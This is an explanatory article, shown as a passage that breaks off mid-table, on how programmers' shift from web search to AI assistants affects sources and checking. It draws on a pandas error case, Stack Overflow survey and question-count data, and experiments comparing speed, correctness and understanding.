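# Using generative AI in place of web search in technical work: what happens to sources and checking

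## How did programmers find and judge answers before AI assistants?

Programmers look things up throughout the day because nobody remembers every command of every library, libraries change between versions, and error messages are often cryptic. For about two decades, they usually used a search engine, which led them to official documentation, tutorials, blogs and question-and-answer sites. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many programmers have put the same questions to an AI assistant, a program that answers questions in ordinary language in a chat window or a code editor. These assistants are built on large language models, which are systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations.

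Web search and AI assistants can lead to the same line of code, but they provide different information with it. A search result usually came with a site, a date and an author, and often with other people's opinions of it. Programmers used these to decide what to believe.

### One lookup, from error to fix

In a case from April 2023, a programmer is using pandas, a free library for handling tables in the programming language Python. One line of the program uses a command named `append` to add a row to a table, which pandas calls a DataFrame. The line used to work, but now the program stops with the message "'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'". ChatGPT was a few months old by then, but the programmer finds and judges an answer by the same steps programmers had followed for years.

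The programmer pastes the message into a search engine and compares the results. The pandas documentation page for `append` says that the command has been deprecated since version 1.4.0 and to use `concat` instead. (A deprecated feature is still included in the software, but its maintainers advise against using it, usually because they plan to remove it.) Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError*, a tutorial on a commercial site, adds that version 2.0.0 removed `append`. The pandas release notes, *What’s new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023), give the date. But a search can just as easily return an older page of the pandas documentation that describes `append` with no warning. That page is just as official as the newer one, and anyone on version 2.0 who follows it will get the same error again.

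Another result is a thread on Stack Overflow, a public site, opened in 2008, where anyone can post or answer a programming question. (The flow of new questions has since fallen steeply.) Chowdhary (2023) posted this exact error there, with the line of code that caused it. Registered users vote posts up or down, and the number beside each post is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In an archived copy of the thread, the question has a score of 97 and the first of its four answers has 149. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which tells later readers only that it solved the asker's problem. Other users can edit a post, and the site keeps the earlier versions. Beside each name is a reputation score, which users earn mostly through votes on their earlier posts. Chowdhary has 1,153, and Peter Mortensen, listed as the latest editor, has 30,738.

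Stack Overflow does not require users to state a version number, so version notes depend on users who care about them. On April 7, four days after the release, the commenter mozway guessed that Chowdhary was using pandas 2.0 and asked for the question and its title to say so. A month later, NeedsToKnow (2023) asked much the same question as Chowdhary in *has the pandas append methods syntax changed*. Mozway pointed to the existing thread and warned that the replacements are fine only if you don't use them in a loop.

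Then comes adaptation. If `df` is the table and `new_row` holds the new values, the old line

`df = df.append(new_row, ignore_index=True)`

becomes

`df = pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([new_row])], ignore_index=True)`

This step goes wrong easily. In *Need help on using .append and .concat*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a user had replaced `append` with `concat` and got a new error, because `concat` belongs to the library as a whole and not to an individual table. NeedsToKnow had followed a hint in Python's error message and tried `_append`, which worked. But by convention, the leading underscore marks a private part of the library, which the maintainers may change without notice.

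### What the signals were good for

*To Reuse or Not To Reuse?* (Liu, Kittur and Myers, 2021) gives the fullest account of how programmers weighed such signals and reports interviews with 15 developers about reusing other people's technical decisions.

Participants judged an answer mainly by the site it was on. All 15 favoured official documentation or sites with a good reputation among programmers. They took an official page as a sign that the software's maintainers stood behind the statement. Seven cared more about the site than about the popularity of a particular post, and one would use any answer from Stack Overflow without checking its votes or whether the asker had accepted it, although some answers there contain errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that votes seemed to matter less because the site already sorts the most upvoted answers to the top, so readers benefit from the votes without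 looking at them.

Dates and version numbers helped readers judge whether an answer still held. Eleven of the 15 wanted up-to-date evidence, and six checked versions before committing to a solution. A date is only a rough guide to the version, so it can make a current answer look outdated or an outdated one look current. One developer said the latest release of the Haskell language was about ten years old and still current. In pandas, advice from March 2023 to use `append` was outdated within weeks.

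Votes showed how many readers had found a post useful, and eight of the developers found high counts reassuring. The author's name and record gave some indication of competence and bias; one developer wondered whether an author praised a tool out of long experience or partiality. Competing answers showed alternatives, which six developers wanted to see, and five looked for agreement between sources. Disagreement could also show the limits of an answer. For example, the warning about loops shows when the `concat` answer is no longer good advice, though the answer itself isn't wrong.

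Nine of the 15 developers checked whether an answer was relevant to their problem before considering whether to trust it. For example, even an excellent comparison of speech recognition tools doesn't help someone who wants text-to-speech. Three said that trying the code mattered more than almost anything else. That share would probably be higher for error messages, because a developer can run a fix and see whether the crash goes away. Liu and colleagues asked about choices such as which framework to adopt, which a quick run can't settle. Ten of the developers had some idea of what evidence to look for but were not confident that it was enough.

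### What researchers saw programmers do

Weighing every signal on every page would take all day, and nobody did it. Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed at the Xerox PARC laboratory in the 1990s, offers an explanation. It borrows from ecologists' models of how animals divide their time between looking for food and eating it. A reader behaves roughly as if maximizing

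R = G / (T_B + T_W)

where G is the value of the information gained, T_B the time spent getting from one source to the next, and T_W the time spent reading within sources. It follows that a reader should leave a page once it yields less per minute than the reader could expect elsewhere, and that when moving between pages is cheap, people will sample many and stay briefly on each. Since they can't know what a page is worth before reading it, they go by its "information scent": the title, the address, the few lines under the link, the general look of the thing.

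In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming*, Brandt, Guo and colleagues (2009) asked 20 Stanford students to build a web chat room and recorded their screens. On average, the students spent 19% of their programming time on the web, in 18 visits. Half of all visits lasted less than 47 seconds. Students used short visits to remind themselves of details, such as where a word goes in a database query, and long ones, lasting up to tens of minutes, to learn something new. They copied about a third of the code in their finished projects from the web, roughly ten lines at a time.

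When they needed a tutorial, the students typically opened several results in separate tabs and skimmed them all. Some judged quality by the amount of advertising or by whether the page showed code in color. One avoided pages with phrases like "free scripts!", reasoning that real developers don't write that way. Another student, faced with an unintelligible error message, searched for its full text and found a message board that showed the faulty code next to a corrected version. The student copied the correction and fixed the bug without fully understanding it.

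Students also checked code inconsistently. They tested it immediately when they were learning from it, but usually trusted it when they were only filling a gap in something they already knew. The snippets were mostly right, but students made small mistakes in adapting them, such as missing one instance of a variable name. When the program later failed, they tended to blame whatever they had written most recently. People were therefore accepting borrowed code carelessly before AI assistants existed, and any comparison with the present should start from what they did rather than assume they checked everything.

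The participants were students, and only one had more than a year of professional experience. The researchers told them to treat the work as a hobby project. To see whether the pattern held outside the lab, Brandt and colleagues also analyzed 101,289 queries to a search portal for Adobe Flex, a framework for web applications, from July 2008, two months before Stack Overflow opened. Of the 252 search sessions they could classify by hand, 78% looked like reminders and 22% like learning. The split is rough because the sessions came from only 19 frequent users.

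Professionals also searched often, at least within their own company's code. Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum, in *How Developers Search for Code* (2015), followed 27 developers at Google for two weeks as they used its internal code search engine. The developers made an average of 12 queries per workday, with a median of 6, and the median session took 90 seconds. A third of the questions they were trying to answer called for example code. The researchers knew these volunteers, who may have been more inclined to search than most. *10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 7 queries among more than 100,000 users of the same tool. Even within a single company, developers who wanted an example considered where in the code it sat and who had written it.

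### The same question to an AI assistant

When a user pastes the pandas error into an AI assistant, it typically replies with a short explanation that `append` is gone and a corrected line that already contains the user's own variable names. Getting code already adapted to the program is a real benefit. Yen, Sultanum and Zhao (2024) interviewed eight programmers for *To Search or To Gen?*, and all of them used AI to fit solutions into their programs. One did so to avoid changing the parameters and variables by hand.

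A model can answer from its training alone or with the help of documents that the system retrieves at the time of the question. Without retrieval, it relies on the statistical traces left by its training text, which contains nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in March 2023 could have learned that `append` was deprecated, but it could not have learned from the published release that `append` had been removed. Retrieval gets around the cutoff if the system fetches the right page and not the old one without the warning. The model still draws on its training as well, so a given sentence in the answer need not come from the fetched page. A coding agent, an AI assistant that also reads files, looks things up, runs commands and changes code over many steps, can do the searching and adapting before the programmer sees anything.

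| Signal | Web search, in the pandas case | AI assistant, training alone | AI assistant with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Visible in the address | None | A link, if the assistant gives one |
| Author | Name and reputation score | None | On the linked page |
| Date and version | Dated comments; "since version 1.4.0" | At best, the model's training cutoff | On the linked page |
| Votes | 149 for the top answer | None | On the linked page, if it has votes |
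| Dissent | Comments about versions and loops | Only caveats the model adds | May vanish when the model merges sources |
| Competing answers | Four in the thread, more on other sites | Usually one | Usually one, from one or more pages |
| Fit to the user's code | Reader adapts it | Already adapted | Already adapted |

Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022) compared using an AI assistant with searching the web in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* They wrote before ChatGPT, mainly with the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot in mind. They acknowledged that both activities start with a request in more or less ordinary language and may return something that needs fixing. But search results mix code with commentary, argument and video, and a programmer may come across a better library while looking through them, whereas the assistant of 2022 only put text into the editor.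 Its answers also lacked provenance, a record of the material they were derived from. This describes the training-alone column well. Retrieval has since restored part of what was missing, though it often takes an extra click to reach.

Designers can show these signals again alongside AI answers. Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, built a chatbot that answers from posts on Kaggle, a data science community, and shows those posts beside the answer with their authors and vote counts. In a test with 28 learners, people rated the generated content as more reliable with the posts than without them, so the posts increased trust without making the answers more correct.

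Source attribution is easy to confuse with verification. Attribution means saying which document or person a statement came from. Verification means checking that an answer is true and fits the case at hand, by running it, testing it or comparing it with a source. If an assistant recommends `append` and cites the old pandas page, its attribution is correct, but the code will still crash on version 2.0. The programmer can verify a recommendation to use `concat` in seconds, even if the assistant cites no source. Running the code doesn't catch every problem, however, since `_append` passes that test but is still a bad idea.

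Programmers using search could hardly reach an answer without seeing where it came from, and they did some checking along the way. With an assistant, the answer comes first and looking at the source is a separate step. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that searching documentation or forums is the activity developers say they drop most when they program with AI.

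## How far have AI assistants replaced web search among programmers?

Most programmers now use both web search and AI assistants. Stack Overflow's annual Developer Survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries in 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that, of the 16,664 people who answered a question about where they look for answers, 83% said they search online and 70% said they ask an AI agent. Web search has held up much better than asking questions in public. People posted fewer than a thousand new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, though the site once received more than 200,000 a month.

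### Reading the survey figures

Respondents could choose more than one answer. Since 83% said they search online and 70% said they ask an AI agent, at least 53% must do both, and AI has completely replaced search for at most 17%. These figures don't show how often people use each tool. Someone who asks an assistant forty times a day and opens a search engine once a week falls into both groups, and so does someone with the opposite habits.

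A smaller survey from February 2026 also found developers using AI alongside other sources. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports how almost 900 users answered questions about learning that the company designed with OpenAI. Only 1% used AI alone, while 58% used it with technical documentation, 54% with other online resources such as search and forums, and 50% with Stack Overflow. Early-career and mid-career developers mostly turned to AI first, but experienced ones were about as likely to start with documentation (30%) as with AI (29%).

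The same survey found that people now use far fewer kinds of learning resources. About 49% used eight or more in 2024, compared with 9% in 2025 and 7% in February 2026. The drop is so sudden that it seems partly due to the company having to adjust the answer options to compare the years. People who don't use AI also used fewer kinds, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

Searching the web and asking an AI also overlap. Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the links, so a programmer who reads only the summary has both searched online and received an AI answer. Stack Overflow complains that these summaries don't bring people to its questions as search engines used to. The share of programmers who still open and compare pages is therefore probably below 83%, though the survey doesn't show how far below. An AI assistant with retrieval may also search the web before it replies.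 Some respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as "AI agents" too, since 63% of AI users in the survey use chatbots and 66% use coding agents.

The respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A programmer who gave up the site for an AI assistant in 2024 is less likely to have seen the invitation, so the survey probably understates how far people have moved away from their old habits. The survey had 103 questions, and only a little over half of the participants answered the one about finding answers. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) warned that the survey software blocks users in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea,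 and that some users in China might have trouble with it.

The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 2026 figure doesn't continue this series exactly, because the survey question changed that year from AI use in the "development process" to AI use in the respondent's "role at work".

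Stack Overflow also has a stake in the results, because it sells AI companies access to its users' questions and answers and benefits if readers conclude that AI still needs human-written knowledge. The percentages deserve more weight than the company's commentary. One result is unflattering to the company: 64% said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while only 16% visit more to check the source of an AI answer.

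### The fall in public questions

The monthly counts of new questions show a much bigger change than the survey does. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists these counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database. The last column below gives each fall as a yearly rate.

| Month | New questions | Yearly rate of change since the previous row |
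|---|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 | |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 | −7% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −58% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −77% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −86% |

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so the second row shows the site almost unaffected by it. After that, the decline was faster in each period than in the one before.

Stack Overflow's question count for a given month shrinks over time, because the Data Explorer counts only questions that still exist and deletions continue long after the month has ended. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) took its figure from the Explorer in early August. By late October, the Explorer showed 1,175 questions for July, nearly a fifth fewer. The count for March 2014 also fell, but only from 207,204 to 207,169.

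Some deletions are automatic. Stack Overflow's software for companies removes certain "dead" questions once they are more than 30 days old, and a similar rule on the public site would explain why the July count shrank so much within three months. A recent count can also rise because the data are incomplete. At the end of October, the Explorer showed 808 questions for the month, but its data only went up to October 24. Since the older months have already had years of deletions, Cornelißen thinks the true decline is probably even steeper than the table suggests.

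These figures count questions asked, but most lookups involved only reading, as when the programmer with the pandas error read Chowdhary's thread. Reading seems to have held up better than asking early on. In 2023 Stack Overflow told The Pragmatic Engineer (*Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*) that its traffic was on average about 5% lower than in 2022, with a 14% drop in April, which it attributed to developers trying GPT-4, a new OpenAI model. The company still argues that the number of questions is a poor measure of the site, Techzine reports. That is a fair point about reading, but the counts remain good evidence that programmers have stopped asking questions there.

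### ChatGPT or the moderators?

Stack Overflow's decline began eight years before ChatGPT, and many users blame the site itself. In an online discussion that Cornelißen describes, they complained about a harsh tone toward beginners and moderators who quickly closed questions or marked them as duplicates. According to Techzine, the site's policy of keeping only a limited number of "high-quality" questions also makes it hard to attract new users. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* reports that developers began joining programming groups on Discord and Telegram around 2020, where asking questions was more relaxed, and that others turned to video.

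All this can explain a slow decline, but not why the yearly loss rose from 7% to 58%, since the site had already been strict for years. Moderation may still have made people quicker to leave once they could ask an AI assistant, which wouldn't close their questions as duplicates.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) tried to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the older decline by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The data cover 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks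 after it.

The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change on Stack Overflow and removes the change that the other sites went through in the same weeks. Suppose Stack Overflow falls to 75% of its earlier volume while the other sites fall to 90% of theirs. The estimated effect is then 1 − 0.75/0.90, or about 17%. The study does the same with a regression:

log(Posts_p,t) = α_p + λ_t + β × Treated_p,t + ε_p,t

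α_p is the usual size of site p, λ_t is the effect of anything that affects all the sites in week t, such as a holiday, and ε_p,t is the remaining variation. Treated_p,t is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means 15% fewer posts (1 − e^−0.163).

That is the average over the whole period after the release. By the end of April 2023, the gap had grown to about 25%. These figures cover questions and answers together. For questions alone, the average fall was about 10% and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

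The result depends on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have moved in step with the other sites. It had done so before ChatGPT's release, and the estimate held up when the researchers allowed each site its own trend. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT through VPNs, which would make the estimate too low. Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

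Most of the collapse came later, and the same comparison can't be used to measure it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that good models soon became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics, which left no unaffected sites to compare with. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, therefore compared Stack Overflow with its own past. They projected the trend from the two years before ChatGPT and found that by November 2025, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below that projection. The site's total question count fell further, by 96%, over roughly the same period, so part of that loss would probably have happened even without ChatGPT.

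A comparison with the past can't rule out other causes that arrived in the same years, but the kinds of questions that disappeared provide some evidence about the cause. Han and colleagues had a language model sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%, though the total shrank so much that the number of advanced questions almost certainly fell too. Unfriendly moderators could also drive away people with easy questions, but the change in subjects is harder to explain that way. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of questions on popular topics, on which models have the most training text, fell relative to rare ones. Han and colleagues found no such shift between 2019 and 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise found larger relative declines for the most widely used programming languages.

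Han and colleagues go further, saying that easy questions vanished almost only from popular topics, but their numbers don't really support this. After ChatGPT, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points for popular tags and by 0.11 for rare ones. The figure for rare tags isn't statistically significant, but that may be only because those tags have so few questions.

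New kinds of questions fared better at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes Sharma and Li's analysis of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 a month. That increase is larger than the total number of questions the site received in September 2026.

Moderation and rival forums probably explain much of the slow decline before 2022, and AI assistants probably explain most of the collapse since then. Nobody has measured how much each contributed after 2022, and it may not be possible to.

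Stack Overflow doesn't dispute that AI has changed what developers do. On October 29, 2026, its senior vice president of community responded to the latest claims that the site is dead in a blog post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), arguing that critics mistake "a change in how people access knowledge" for the disappearance of the knowledge and of the company. AI companies use Stack Overflow's answers to train models and to give them material when a user asks a question, so developers may be reading something that came from the site without visiting it. The post also says that developers report asking more advanced questions. That may be true of those who still ask on the site, but hardly anyone does. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) found that many individual developers now regard the site as more of an archive.

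### How people chose between the tools

Surveys can show that people use both tools, but not why they pick one at a given moment. Yen and colleagues asked about this choice in eight interviews. The participants were 24 to 29 years old, had programmed for more than four years and used AI to generate code about 12 times a week. They described 28 recent problems, and in 26 of them they had gone through more than two rounds of searching and prompting ChatGPT. The researchers had asked for examples that included web search, so this count is weak evidence of how common it is to combine the two.

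In most of the cases, participants turned to either tool when the other failed. They had no explicit rule for choosing and relied largely on trial and error, but the researchers identified seven factors that influenced their choice.

The choice between web search and ChatGPT depended partly on what programmers already knew. They searched the web when a subject was unfamiliar, partly because they feared they couldn't tell whether an AI answer was correct. They asked ChatGPT about things they had half forgotten, such as the details of a command. They also searched when their goal was vague, since they could learn the right terms and see possible approaches from a page of varied results. Once they could state the problem precisely, they preferred to ask ChatGPT.

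Four factors concerned the answers. Six of the eight gave up and searched if ChatGPT kept repeating a wrong answer. Four confirmed generated code on the web before applying it, because the web had several explanations and signs of credibility such as votes. They also searched when they needed the latest documentation. One reason to use AI was that its answers were easy to adapt, although two people admitted they sometimes skipped checking and missed mistakes. The seventh factor was luck. Some people gave ChatGPT a vague problem, hoping it would happen to solve it.

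By these factors, the pandas case would have called for a search first, because `append` had been removed only days earlier, and then ChatGPT to adapt the new line.

These interviews were about an early version of ChatGPT, and some of the reasons for searching have weakened since. Retrieval can supply recent documentation, and a coding agent that runs its own code sometimes gets out of a loop of wrong answers without help. Programmers' familiarity with the area still seems to matter. In the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that people who develop with AI use it mostly to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, though the harm a mistake could do there may matter more than familiarity.

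### When a coding agent does the lookup

All seven factors depend on a person deciding where to look next, but a coding agent makes many of those decisions. The share of developers using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow.

If the programmer with the pandas error asks an agent to fix the program, the agent can run it, read the error message and check which version of pandas is installed. It may then fetch a documentation page or rely on its training. It replaces `append` with `concat`, runs the program again and reports that the error is gone. The programmer sees a changed line and perhaps a sentence of explanation. If the agent opened the outdated documentation page, the programmer will learn of it only by reading the record of the agent's steps.

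In one respect this is better than the old lookup, because the agent can check which version the programmer is using, while the commenter mozway had to guess Chowdhary's. The agent can also test the new line before the programmer sees it. In terms of foraging theory, the agent does most of the work of moving between sources and reading them, so it can do lookups that would never have been worth a programmer's time.

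But the programmer no longer sees the results the agent passed over, or their dates and comments. Techzine quotes one observer who says it's much easier to ask an agent for code and click accept, "regardless of the provenance of that code". Programmers also accepted code from the web carelessly, as the Stanford students did, but they had at least chosen the page. Colleagues may also lose a common reference point. Cornelißen describes teams in which five people ask their agents the same question and get five slightly different answers, whereas one of them might once have shared a link to a thread.

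Agents also make it harder to say whether AI has replaced search. A programmer could truthfully report in a survey that they asked an AI agent and didn't search online, even though the agent may have run twenty searches and read the pages it found.

Stack Overflow has started to build for such readers. Stack Overflow for Agents, in beta in October 2026, is an exchange where agents share what they have found and verify solutions. According to *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, a PHP Architect podcast episode about the service, agents use blueprints and posts headed "Today I Learned" more than questions and answers.

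## Do programmers do better work with an AI assistant than with a search engine?

In experiments that compare the two directly, programmers usually get more done in a given time with an AI assistant than with a search engine. There is less evidence on correctness, but the features people finish seem to work about equally often with either tool. But people tend to understand the code less well when they use an assistant, especially if they are learning something new. An overall verdict on which tool is better can mislead, because the same experiment can find a gain in speed and a loss in understanding.

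### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, gave 44 computer science students one programming task each and an hour to do it. (This is a different Liu from the one who interviewed 15 developers.) They randomly assigned 23 students to ChatGPT and 21 to Stack Overflow, and allowed no other help. Some students solved an algorithm puzzle, such as finding the longest string that two texts have in common, some used existing libraries to write a program that reads text from images, and some fixed bugs in a program they were given.

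The ChatGPT users wrote better code than the Stack Overflow users for the algorithm puzzles (an average score of 38.7 out of 100 against 5.0) and the library task (56.2 against 27.4). The Stack Overflow users did better at debugging (84.2 against 65.9).

Only three to five people used each tool on each task, so a single person could change the result. The best score on the library task, 82.3, came from a Stack Overflow user, but the other two in that group scored 0. The debugging result is weak because one ChatGPT user scored 0 on one of the two tasks, while the other three averaged 93, slightly above the Stack Overflow group's 90. The algorithm result is firmer, since nine of the 12 Stack Overflow users scored 0 and only one of the 13 ChatGPT users did. But these students couldn't search the rest of the web or open the documentation, and few programmers would rely on Stack Overflow alone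 for a puzzle like that.

ChatGPT users were clearly faster than the Stack Overflow group only on the algorithm puzzles. On the easiest puzzle, ChatGPT users first ran their program after 22 minutes on average, compared with 51 minutes for the Stack Overflow group. The ChatGPT users then spent about 24 more minutes correcting the program before it passed a test or time ran out. Seven people complained that they had to understand the generated code before they could improve it.

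*Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI assistant with web search. The 32 participants each changed two unfamiliar programs, one that drew charts and one that displayed 3D scenes. Each program needed four small changes, and participants had 20 minutes. They used a search engine for one program and an assistant inside the code editor for the other. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The researchers designed it to explain code and deliberately left out a feature for generating it.

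The programmers completed more of the changes with the assistant. The paper reports a gain of 0.47 changes, but that is a coefficient from a type of statistical model that normally works with logarithms. If this one did too, the gain was about 60% (e^0.47 ≈ 1.6). The programmers took about the same time per change with both tools. They also scored about the same on a quiz about the code, even though the assistant was meant to help people understand code.

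The gain was statistically significant for the 16 professionals, most of whom were researchers, but not for the 16 students. That doesn't prove that the two groups differed, but their questions suggest why they might have. One of the changes involved "annular wedges", the chart library's name for segments of a ring. The term appeared several times in the program, but only professionals used it in their questions. Asking an assistant seems to take some of the same skill as searching, because knowing the right word helps with both.

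In *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024) had 24 people write three short Python programs, one with only a web browser, one with a browser and GitHub Copilot, and one with a browser and a chat tool that used GPT-3. With either AI tool, they implemented about 65% more of the requirements in the same time than with the browser alone. The share of implemented features that passed the tests didn't differ significantly, and neither did a standard measure of how easy the code would be to maintain.

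Only four participants used the browser alongside Copilot, and only two used it alongside the chat tool. Weber and colleagues didn't test understanding, but one participant said they put less effort into understanding the code. Another finished in under four minutes by pasting the task description into the assistant, apparently without checking the result thoroughly. One participant pointed out that tasks at work rarely come with instructions that can be copied, so the gain there may be smaller.

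### When web search did better

An experiment with more general questions gives a better idea of when search helps. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly assigned 112 people in the United States to use an imitation of either ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5-turbo, or Google Search. They excluded invalid responses and people who failed attention checks, leaving 95 participants. The Google group took 18.75 minutes to complete three tasks, 65.2% longer than the ChatGPT group's 11.35. Their average scores were almost the same, at 8.77 and 8.55 out of 10, but only because each tool did better on different tasks.

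Participants first had to name the first woman in space and give her age at the time. Everyone in the ChatGPT group got full marks, while the Google group averaged 8.19. The top search result contained the answer, but it mentioned several people, and some participants picked the wrong one.

Next, participants had to list five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati. Both groups scored nearly full marks for finding booking sites, but most of the ChatGPT group's links led only to home pages. When Xu and colleagues counted only links to flights on the right route, the Google group scored 8.88 and the ChatGPT group 5.00.

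The last task was to check three statements about the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. The Google group scored 8.37 and the ChatGPT group 5.83. One statement gave the summit's dates as December 7 to 15, but it ended on the 18th. When Xu and colleagues asked the model whether this statement was true, it answered yes, but when they asked when the summit took place, it gave the right dates. In the ChatGPT group, 70.8% accepted the false statement. That group still rated the quality of its information higher than the Google group did, and the two groups trusted their tools about equally.

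Search was most useful when the question contained a mistake. A web page gives the same dates whatever the reader believes, but a model's answer depends partly on how the question is worded. In the pandas case, "Is `append` the right way to add a row?" invites the assistant to agree, while "How do I add a row in version 2.0?" does not. Search also did better when people needed a particular page, such as a list of flights on one route. For a simple fact, search mostly gave people more to read and more chances to pick the wrong name.

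Searching well also took skill. On the fact-checking task, people with more education scored higher with Google, while education made no difference with ChatGPT. However, the ChatGPT group did worse at every level of education, including the lowest.

### More finished code, less understanding

*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviews 39 peer-reviewed studies published up to December 2024. Most found considerable benefits, commonly faster development and less time spent searching for code. The studies had conflicting results on whether assistants improve code quality. Some warned that programmers were relying on the tool for too much of their thinking, but few studies followed programmers over time.

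Two experiments from 2026 tested what people understood afterwards. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland do two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each, such as adding features to a Snake game. The participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one task with any AI tools they liked and the other without AI, and could use Stack Overflow and the rest of the web for both.

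The researchers gave points only for features that worked, so their main score combines speed with correctness. The median score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. People also seemed to finish sooner with AI, in a median of 43 minutes compared with 63. But this difference was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at each person's first task, where experience from an earlier task couldn't have affected the result. The evidence that AI helped people complete more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helped them finish sooner.

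To test understanding, the researchers had another AI model write questions about each person's own program, and threw out any that were trivial or made no sense. Participants might have to say where the program performed a certain step or why they had chosen a particular method. They could look at their code but couldn't search the web or ask an assistant. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% after working with AI and 100% after working without it. After adjusting for the task, experience and other factors, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 11), which is a fairly small loss compared with the gain in finished work.

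The loss was much larger on the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests for a program that manages movies. The median score was 100 with AI and 42.5 without, but people who used AI answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for the others. Only about a dozen master's students did this task, so the exact figures are uncertain. Among bachelor's students, the averages were almost the same, at 82% and 85%, perhaps because their tasks left them fewer choices to explain.

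### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people learning Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, all knew Python but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it.

All participants had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the trial measures the effect of having an assistant in addition to search. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says the assistant could see participants' code and produce the correct solution whenever they asked. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so the unfavorable result goes against its commercial interest.

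Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without using AI. The assistant group scored 4.15 points lower. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap appeared at every level of experience, including among people who had programmed for seven years or more, and was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

The assistant group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Everyone in that group completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time. The comparison probably understates the time saved, since nobody knows how long those four would have needed.

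In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with the assistant were clearly faster. The researchers noticed that people without it were struggling with basic Python unrelated to Trio, so they added hints for everyone in the main trial. The time an assistant saves seems to depend on how many such obstacles it removes. Some participants also spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

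Shen and Tamkin think people without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. That group had a median of three errors, compared with one in the assistant group. Some errors, such as a warning that the program had never waited for an operation to finish, required an understanding of how Trio works. The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't vary the number of errors independently, so it can't show that they caused the difference in learning.

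Not everyone who used the assistant learned little. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people into six groups by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
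| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
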